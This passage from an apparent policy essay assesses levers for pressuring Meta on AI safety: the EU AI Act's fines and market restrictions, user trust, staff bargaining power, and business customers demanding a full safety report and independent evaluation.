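A campaign against Meta therefore needs to threaten something Meta values more than its reputation. Legal action supported by internal documents has the best evidence of working. The AI Act adds a more direct threat, because the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $6 billion for Meta. It can also restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. Meta copied wording from a code it had refused to sign, which suggests that it takes the Act seriously. But the Commission has not yet used these powers against Meta's AI models, and copying wording is much easier than changing a release.

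Users' trust is another possible source of pressure. Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay suggests that he will give up several months of sales to keep that trust, if he is telling the whole story. Campaigners could use his concern to win better protection for private information, since people can tell when an agent reads their messages without permission. It would be much harder to make shoppers care how Meta tests for biological weapons.

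It is unclear how much pressure staff could put on Meta. Kan and colleagues report that Meta has offered leading researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each, and sometimes more than $1 billion, so losing a few of them over safety could be very expensive. But people who joined Meta for such offers may be less likely to leave over a safety policy than those who chose Anthropic for its values. Most employees have much less bargaining power. In May 2026 Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and staff complained about plans to record their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

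Business customers may be the most promising new source of pressure, although no campaign has shown that they will apply it. A bank or hospital considering Muse Wonder could refuse to sign a contract until Meta publishes the full safety report and lets an independent evaluator check it. Meta has already promised the report and says it supports independent evaluators, so it would find it hard to object on principle. If it refused, it would lose a sale to Anthropic or OpenAI.
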